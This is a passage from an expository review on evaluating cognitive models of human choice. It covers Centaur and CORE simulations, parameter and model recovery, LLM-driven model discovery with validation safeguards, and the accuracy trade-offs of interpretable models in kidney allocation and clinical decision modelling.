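| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 | People do better when they also see what the other option would have paid |
| Risky and delayed rewards | 9 of 13 | People prefer the option that wins more often, even if the two are worth the same |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | Clearer instructions lead to more planning |
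| Function and category learning | 9 of 14 | People learn better when they practise one rule at a time |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | People can detect ungrammatical sentences |

Binz and Schulz suggest that CORE did worst on language and social judgement because people bring knowledge to these tasks from outside the laboratory, while CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. CORE also failed in some cases to match the course of people's learning. In one condition, it improved over trials although people did not. Six more effects were in the right direction but not statistically significant. Some of these are not fully reliable in people either, since they reappeared in only 65% to 85% of samples when Binz and Schulz resampled the human participants.

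The test was lenient in other ways. An effect counted as reproduced if it was significant and in the right direction, even if its size was quite wrong. Where the original study had predicted no effect, a nonsignificant result was enough.

Simulation also shows that models with similar scores can differ in the behaviour they reproduce. Removing forgetting from CORE raised its NLL by only 0.023 per choice but reduced the number of effects it reproduced from 50 to 42. Most of the lost effects, such as how people adjust their risk-taking to the situation, depended on the current trial or context. A researcher who had set a margin of 0.03 would have treated the two versions as equally good.

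### Centaur's predictions and its own choices

Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on human choices, is a clearer example of a model that predicts well but simulates poorly. Namazova and colleagues first tested it on a reversal task with two options. It predicted the choices of an artificial Q-learning agent better than off-the-shelf Llama 3.1, the language model it is based on, did. But when each model made its own choices, Centaur adapted less to the reversal than Llama did, and in some runs it chose the same option throughout.

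Centaur predicted people's choices in the Horizon Task, which was part of its training data, about as well as a cognitive model did. But when Centaur did the task itself, it didn't explore more if more choices remained, which is the effect the task was designed to measure. On a card-sorting test from outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did, and a cognitive model predicted people's choices better than Centaur.

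One explanation is that Centaur relies too heavily on patterns in people's past choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) report that Centaur can outperform cognitive models even without a task description, but does worse than they do on other tasks when it receives no choice history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this further on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading ones, and on two tasks with only the choices. A model can therefore outscore a cognitive model without any information about the task, by using habits in people's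 choices that the cognitive model leaves out.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this, since Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the transcript shows someone pressing other keys despite the instruction, a good model should predict that they will keep doing so. The transcripts without instructions still included the stimuli and rewards, from which a model could infer much of the task. Centaur predicted best with the original transcripts, so it made some use of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

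Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated these sources of information more carefully. They trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur, some of which predicted new participants as well as Centaur does. They then tested eight of these models on 27 experiments. In one condition they kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with vague phrases, such as "some points" for the number of points won. They measured how much of the model's improvement over guessing remained:

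$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of options. $R$ is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

Removing the instructions left an average $R$ of 0.84. Hiding the details of stimuli and feedback reduced it to −0.12, and leaving only the choices and a minimal description of the possible responses reduced it to −0.26. For a model with an NLL of 0.500 on a two-option task, these values correspond to NLLs of 0.531, 0.716 and 0.743, compared with 0.693 for guessing. On average, then, the models relied mainly on what participants saw and were told. However, Oh and Gobet found that choice history was enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, so the shortcut seems to work on some tasks but not in general.

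These tests show what a trained model relies on, not how much information the choices contain. A model trained only on choice histories could at least learn to guess, so if a model scores worse than guessing, that must be partly because the test transcripts are unlike the ones it was trained on.

Some of Centaur's creators have since responded to parts of this criticism. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) accept that models like Centaur diverge from people in places, but argue that an imperfect simulator can still help researchers find theories, because it only has to get right the differences between the theories they are comparing. Three of the team helped build Centaur, and Strittmatter also worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Binz and Schulz, the first and last authors on the original Centaur paper, now describe a good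 fit to human choices as necessary but not sufficient, which is why they simulated CORE.

### Parameter and model recovery

Even two models that behave alike may do so through different mechanisms. Before interpreting a fitted model, a researcher can check whether the experiment could have revealed the mechanism.

In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, fits the same model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. If the simulated people have learning rates between 0.1 and 0.7 but the estimates hardly correlate with them, then differences between real people's estimates mean little, however well the model predicts. This can easily happen with the learning rate and inverse temperature in Q-learning, unless there are many trials or the task makes the effects of the two parameters easier to tell apart.

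Model recovery applies the same idea to whole models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset, and counts how often the model that generated the data wins. Suppose Q-learning wins on 90 of the 100 datasets that it generated, but also on 40 of the 100 that a habit model generated. If both models were equally plausible beforehand, a win for Q-learning on the real data means the probability that Q-learning produced them is only $90/(90+40)$, or 69%. This calculation also assumes that one of the two models is correct.

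Model recovery works differently when one candidate is a flexible network. Eckstein and colleagues could usually identify which of their models had generated a simulated dataset, because the less flexible models couldn't reproduce the behaviour of the more flexible ones. But if Q-learning generated the data, a network can score about as well, and the researcher has to choose Q-learning for its simplicity.

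Different weights can produce the same predictions, so a network's individual weights are not worth recovering, but researchers can check whether a description of the network is recoverable. Eckstein and colleagues fitted Memory-ANN to synthetic data and again found that parts of its memory tracked the last few rewards while others tracked the whole history. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an accident of training, though this doesn't show that people's memories work the same way.

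### Checking programs that a language model writes

Automated searches make these checks more important, because a search that tries hundreds of programs may find one that scores well for a bad reason. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* introduces DisCo, a search with two safeguards. A "Validator" rejects a program if its predictions involve random numbers, use the choice being predicted, or depend on later trials. It detects dependence on later trials by corrupting them and checking whether earlier predictions change. A "Cleaner" looks for parameters whose estimates correlate strongly with those of another parameter or hardly vary between people. It then prompts the language model for a simpler program and keeps that program if it scores about as well.

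The researchers ran the search with and without these safeguards on a two-stage planning task. Without the Validator, up to 17.8% of the accepted programs used random numbers and up to 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. None used future outcomes. These violations could make scores look much better. When the search started from a model without planning, the final programs had an average BIC (lower is better) of 221 with both safeguards and 158 with neither. A program that used the choice it was predicting could give every choice a probability of 0.99, for an NLL of 0.01, without describing any psychological process.

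The parameters also became harder to interpret without the Validator. In three example runs with it, people whose choices involved more planning tended to be younger and to have higher IQ scores, as earlier studies had found. The correlations were weak (about −0.2 with age and 0.12 to 0.19 with IQ) but consistent. Without the Validator, one run gave the same result and another added a link between age and a different parameter. In the last run, the links with planning disappeared, and the correlation between inverse temperature and IQ changed from about 0.15 to −0.13. That run's BIC was 173, so a researcher who looked only at the score would have preferred it.

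The Cleaner doesn't replace a recovery test. Estimates of two parameters may correlate because the data can't separate the parameters, or because people who learn fast also tend to choose consistently. Only simulation with known parameter values can distinguish these explanations.

### What people say while they choose

Choices alone may not contain enough information to identify a mechanism. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 72 people to explain their reasoning aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model then searched for a program to describe each person, once using only the choices and once using the spoken reasoning as well.

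With the spoken reasoning, the search found programs with a lower BIC on held-out choices for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was significant. For 69.4%, the best program belonged to a different family. For many participants, it changed from an "explicit comparator" program, which calculates the difference between two options' values, to an "integrated utility" program, which first combines each option's gains, losses and probabilities into one value.

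This is good evidence that the choices hadn't identified the mechanism, but weaker evidence that the spoken reasoning did. If three families were equally common and the two searches assigned people to them independently, 67% of people would change family by chance. Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches on the same choices would disagree, and with only 19 choices per person, they may disagree often.

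Some of the changes may also make no difference to behaviour. A softmax over two options uses only the difference between their values, so a program that calculates this difference first makes the same predictions as one that passes both values to the softmax. No amount of choice data could distinguish the two programs, though people's reports of how they reasoned might.

### How to separate tied models

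Models that score equally on familiar tasks may score differently on new ones. On held-out participants from the experiments used in training, Oh and Gobet's eight models had NLLs between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, the range was 0.788 to 1.033, nearly nine times as wide. A new condition is most useful when a researcher picks it because the models predict different behaviour in it. For example, the standard model of DisCo's reversal task explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes, whereas DisCo's best program explains them by how fast people forget the options they don't choose. If forgetting is the cause, the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they should take to return to it once it becomes the best one. An experimenter could test this by directly varying how long people ignore the option.

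Data other than choices can also help separate tied models. People responded faster when Memory-ANN's "reward sensitivity" was high, which supports Eckstein and colleagues' interpretation of it. But to separate two tied models using response times or brain recordings, a researcher has to work out what each model predicts about them. A brain signal that tracks Memory-ANN's separate memory of past rewards would be evidence against ordinary Q-learning, though not conclusive, because the brain may record rewards that don't influence the choice.

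A well-designed experiment can also save a great many trials. After a single unrewarded choice in the earlier example, Q-learning gave a 0.44 probability of repeating it, whereas the drift-to-the-other rule gave 0.63. If the drift rule is right, each such trial favours it by an average of

$$0.63\ln\frac{0.63}{0.44} + 0.37\ln\frac{0.37}{0.56} \approx 0.073$$

nats. About 41 of these trials should be enough to make the data 20 times as probable under the drift rule as under Q-learning. If the two probabilities were 0.68 and 0.66 instead, it would take about 3,300.

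Jagadish and colleagues automated this kind of design for choices between two products described by up to five features. In each of 25 rounds, a language model designed experiments for which two theories predicted different choices, Centaur generated the choices, and the system rewrote the theory that did worse. The two starting theories were well-known rules. One chooses the product that is better on the most reliable feature on which the two differ, and the other chooses the product that is better on more features.

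The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' predictions of how often people would choose each product had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the starting rules. Two theories that the system had found using human participants had errors of 0.018, but it had developed them on these same ten experiments.

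The task avoided Centaur's known weaknesses because its trials were independent and participants received no feedback. Jagadish and colleagues expect a simulator's errors to matter more as the predictions of rival theories become more similar, and they recommend switching to human participants at that point.

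## How much accuracy an interpretable model is worth

Even in a fair comparison with plenty of data, the interpretable model may be slightly less accurate than the network. Whether being able to read the model is worth the extra errors depends on how serious the errors are and whether people who read the model find anything to correct.

### Losses on tabular data

Most measurements of the loss come from tabular data rather than sequences of choices. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, fitted four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks, to 13 fairly small datasets. On the eight classification tasks, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, a spline additive model had 0.900, and a linear model had 0.883. The additive model adds up one smooth curve for each input. It has no interactions, so the effect of one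 input can't depend on the value of another. Guessing scores 0.5, so the additive model kept about 96% of the black boxes' improvement over guessing. The loss may be larger in practice, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a practitioner would pick the best one for each dataset.

Selbæk and Hammer mainly tested methods that explain black boxes. One popular method, SHAP, divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. They turned these contributions into one curve per input, and the sum of the curves had an AUC of 0.895. So someone who keeps a black box but interprets it only through such curves gets the black box's better predictions without learning about the interactions behind them.

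*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In regression tasks, modern additive models and short formulas found by automated search clearly beat linear models. In classification tasks, which include predicting a choice, most methods' scores overlapped and no stable ranking emerged. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model instead of a black box can therefore depend on which interpretable model is used. The study compared these methods only with one another, so it can't show how large that loss is.

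These results carry over to sequential behaviour only in part. In tabular data, someone has already chosen which facts about each case matter, whereas in a bandit task the modeller must first turn the history into columns. For example, a reward should make a person more likely to choose left only if it came from the left. The effect of the reward column therefore depends on the choice column, and an additive model given the two separately would miss this. The tabular studies suggest that readable models lose little accuracy when the inputs are well chosen. They do not measure the loss when a model must learn which parts of the history to retain, which was the main weakness of Q-learning in Eckstein and colleagues' data.

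### Kidneys that are hard to place

An average loss can also hide where the errors occur. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) studies kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can depart from this order when a kidney is hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients at the top of the list.

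The models predict the probability $p$ that somebody will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to skipping the order unnecessarily. The expected penalty is then $1-p$ for keeping the order and $0.5p$ for skipping it, so skipping is better when $p$ is below 2/3.

The researchers used two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each model gives a 99% interval for $p$ and recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. If both models abstain, or they recommend opposite actions, the system leaves the decision to a person. In the study, XGBoost, a black box that combines many trees, stood in for the person. The table gives results for 21,574 kidneys held out from fitting.

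| Kidneys | Share | Accuracy, readable system | Accuracy, XGBoost | Cost, readable system | Cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models recommend the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree recommends one | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set recommends one | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% | – | 0.202 |
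| All, with XGBoost deciding deferred cases | 100% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Overall, the readable system was 1.3 points less accurate than XGBoost, and its decisions cost 9.1% more. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model made a recommendation. The gap was larger for the kidneys the system was meant to save. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys with reasonable quality scores, the readable system flagged 70.1% for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 75.9%, a difference of 159 kidneys.

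Although the offers come one after another, each kidney is a single row in the data. The outcome combines the decisions of many surgeons and patients, so the study doesn't show how well a readable model would describe one surgeon's choices over time.

### Models of clinicians' decisions

Two models of doctors' decisions come closer to the comparisons in psychology. The first, INTERPOLE, by Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, predicts whether a doctor will order an MRI scan for a patient who may be developing dementia. It assumes that the doctor holds a belief $b_t$, a probability for each of three states: normal, mildly impaired and demented. After an action $a_t$ and a test result $z_t$, the belief changes by

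$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s b_t(s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,O(z_t\mid a_t,s')$$

where $T$ is how likely the doctor thinks the patient is to move from one state to another, and $O$ how likely the doctor thinks each result is in each state. Both may be wrong about the disease, since they describe the doctor's reasoning. Each action has a typical belief $\mu_a$, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose typical belief is closest:

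$$\pi(a\mid b)=\frac{e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_{a'}\rVert^2}}$$

Suppose there are only two states, impaired and healthy, and the typical belief in impairment is 0.6 for ordering a scan and 0.2 for not ordering one. The boundary is then at 0.4. With $\eta = 10$, a doctor whose belief in impairment is 0.5 orders a scan with probability 0.83.

The second model is a recurrent decision tree from *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022). At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of the latest observations and a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's history, then turns that sum into a probability of going right. The end of each path gives the probability of each action and a new summary for the next visit. Because the branches are probabilities instead of yes-or-no rules, gradient descent can fit the whole tree. The tree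 starts small and grows a new branch only where this improves predictions on separate data.

| Decision and number of patients | Readable model | AUC, readable model | AUC, RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scan, 1,737 (Hüyük and colleagues) | INTERPOLE | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MRI scan, 1,625 (Pace and colleagues) | INTERPOLE, refitted | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| MRI scan, 1,625 (Pace and colleagues) | POETREE | 0.62 | 0.59 |
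| Antibiotics in intensive care, 4,222 (Pace and colleagues) | POETREE | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Readability appears not to reduce accuracy on MRI scans, but an AUC of 0.61 is not far above guessing. The tie may mean only that the inputs, a dementia rating and the previous scan result, are poor predictors of what doctors will do. INTERPOLE's score also fell from 0.60 to 0.44 on nearly the same data, which shows how much a baseline's score can depend on who fits it. For antibiotics, POETREE's probabilities were less accurate than the RNN's, with a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.19 against 0.16.

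The table also shows POETREE before it is simplified into a tree a clinician could read. In that version, each branching point weighs all the observations together. To make the tree readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight at each point, which leaves a threshold on a single observation. This reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 74.7% for scans and from 79.9% to 75.9% for antibiotics, and using the tree's own forecasts of the other observations recovered less than a point. For scans, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.59, level with the RNN. The main comparison therefore leaves out most of the performance lost by making the model readable.

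Both teams asked clinicians to judge the models, but neither tested whether clinicians could use them. Pace and colleagues asked five British clinicians to rate out of ten how well they could understand each model. A simple tree with no memory got 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and the RNN 0.3. But the simple tree had an AUC of only 0.53 for scans. Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians which display best expressed a given statement about a patient. All nine preferred INTERPOLE's picture of changing beliefs to the raw records, and seven preferred its decision boundaries to a display of the rewards a doctor might be pursuing.

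One of the nine clinicians made a more useful comment, liking the picture but calling the statement it illustrated false, because guidelines recommend an MRI mainly to rule out other causes of the symptoms, not to diagnose dementia. If the clinician is right, this undermines the study's finding that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. Hüyük and colleagues counted scans that could hardly have changed the doctor's belief about dementia, but such a scan may still have ruled out a tumour. Because the model was readable, an expert could dispute an assumption that its AUC could not have revealed.

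*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits a tree to clinicians' past decisions and recommends the treatments they chose most often for similar patients, with an option to take outcomes into account. A model used this way repeats any mistake that most clinicians make, so it matters much more whether someone can find the mistake.

### Ten more errors per 1,000 predictions

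Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend treatment, and the readable model is one percentage point less accurate than the network. It makes 10 more errors for every 1,000 patients. Reading the model can make up for these errors only if it exposes other mistakes. Fitting would usually remove a rule that clearly contradicts the data, so the mistakes worth looking for are mostly in the data themselves.

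In the kidney study, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of their system's rules with medical research. The agent suggested keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury. The rules would allocate these kidneys out of the usual order because they have been hard to place, but recent studies suggest that many work well after a transplant. XGBoost learned from the same records and may well have learned the same pattern. No doctor has confirmed the eight reversals. Even if they are right, making them would probably lower the system's measured accuracy, because the test data record the old decisions.

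In the hospital, suppose past records have taught both models the same mistake, which affects 30 patients in every 1,000. An expert who reads the readable model has a 60% chance of noticing it. With the network, the hospital can still check predictions for different kinds of patients, which gives a 20% chance. The readable model then prevents an expected $0.4 \times 30 = 12$ more of these mistakes, slightly more than the 10 errors it adds. If the expert's chance were only 50%, it would prevent 9 and the network would be the better choice. In general, the readable model is worth its loss if

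$$(p_{\text{readable}} - p_{\text{network}})\; m\; c_m > \ell\; c_\ell$$

where each $p$ is the chance of finding the mistake, $m$ is the number of cases it affects per 1,000, $\ell$ is the number of extra errors per 1,000, and $c_m$ and $c_\ell$ are the costs of each kind.

The answer can easily change when some errors do more harm than others. If the shared mistake is a missed infection and the extra errors are unnecessary blood tests that do a fifth as much harm, a 7-point advantage in finding the mistake is enough. An inspection also takes the same amount of work whether the hospital makes 1,000 predictions or a million. But experts sometimes "correct" rules that were right, and those errors must be added to the right-hand side of the inequality. The largest $\ell$ that satisfies the inequality would be a sensible margin for a non-inferiority test.

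### Measuring people and testing theories

A psychologist who wants to measure individuals doesn't act on single predictions, so 10 more errors per 1,000 do no direct harm. Reliability, the share of the variation in people's estimates that reflects real differences between them, matters more. Suppose people's true learning rates correlate at 0.3 with a symptom score. With a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.27, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 107 people. With a reliability of 0.4, the correlation would drop to about 0.19, and detecting it would take about 216. It would be reasonable to give up a percentage point of accuracy for a parameter reliable enough to halve the size of the study. The missing mechanism could distort the parameter, but a researcher can check this by adding the mechanism and seeing whether people's estimates change.

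When the purpose is to test a theory, the accuracy lost by not using a network can be compared with the difference that the theory predicts. If a model with learning beats one without it by eight points, and a network beats the better model by one more, that extra point is unlikely to reverse the conclusion that learning matters. If learning adds only half a point, the patterns that the network has found could easily explain the improvement. A theorist also has less reason to accept the loss permanently, since the trials that only the network predicts correctly may show what to add to the theory.

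### Objections on both sides

The 60% is the least certain number in the hospital example, because none of the studies described here measured how often people find mistakes in a readable model. Billa and colleagues use the number of coefficients in a linear model, or of nodes in a tree, as a stand-in for readability. But a short rule doesn't help someone who doesn't know what its inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, then built models from the inputs that were both useful and well understood. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they judged the resulting explanations only "at face value" and left tests with users for later. A direct test would plant mistakes in several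 models, then count how many mistakes clinicians found and how many sound rules they changed. Without such a test, the benefit of reading a model is largely an assumption, including in Rudin's argument for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

The objection to accepting a small loss in accuracy is that it may fall mostly on one group. If all 10 extra errors occur among 50 of the 1,000 patients, that group's error rate rises by 20 percentage points. The same can happen with choice data. In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best baseline for its readability would have meant nearly twice the loss in NLL for people with bipolar disorder as for healthy people. Pollack and colleagues show which kidneys account for their loss, but not whether it affects some groups of waiting patients more than others. A network can also predict poorly for one group, so researchers need to score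 both models on each group before comparing averages.

### Sending only some cases to a black box

If most of the loss comes from a minority of cases, it may be enough to hand over those cases. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, put an explicit price on this. Their trees minimise

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{share of cases deferred}$$

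where $\lambda$ is the accuracy somebody would give up to have one more case explained. Suppose 100 training cases reach the same end point of a tree. The tree's answer is wrong for 20 of them and the black box for 12. At $\lambda = 0.05$, deferring costs $12 + 5 = 17$, less than 20, so the tree defers them all. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it costs 22, and the tree answers for itself. Either way, the tree makes the decision to defer, so a person can read why it deferred.

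The researchers compared three ways of building such trees on 15 real datasets. The simplest fits an ordinary tree first and then decides where to defer to the black box. On average, the methods' error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so a hybrid doesn't seem to need a special algorithm unless the black box is much better in some regions than in others.

In a task with photographs of birds, a network recognised features that a person could name, and a tree identified the bird from those features. The tree matched the accuracy of a standard model while explaining 57% of its answers and deferring the rest. But it was eight levels deep, so it could have had up to 256 end points. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because they considered deeper ones too hard to interpret.

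The kidney system defers when its readable models are uncertain or disagree, whether or not the black box would do better. Schwartz and colleagues' rule would defer different cases. With a penalty of 0.02 per deferred kidney, for example, it would also defer kidneys for which only one model made a recommendation, because XGBoost reduced the cost for these by at least 0.045. The system would then defer about 21% of kidneys instead of 6.5%, and its average cost would fall from 0.143 to about 0.135, close to XGBoost's 0.131.

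In a hybrid for choice data, Q-learning would also have to keep updating its values on the trials it deferred; otherwise its later predictions would be based on an incomplete history. The rule for deferring could use quantities a person can understand, such as the number of trials since the last reward. If the hybrid deferred mostly just after reversals, a psychologist would know to look there for the mechanism Q-learning lacks.
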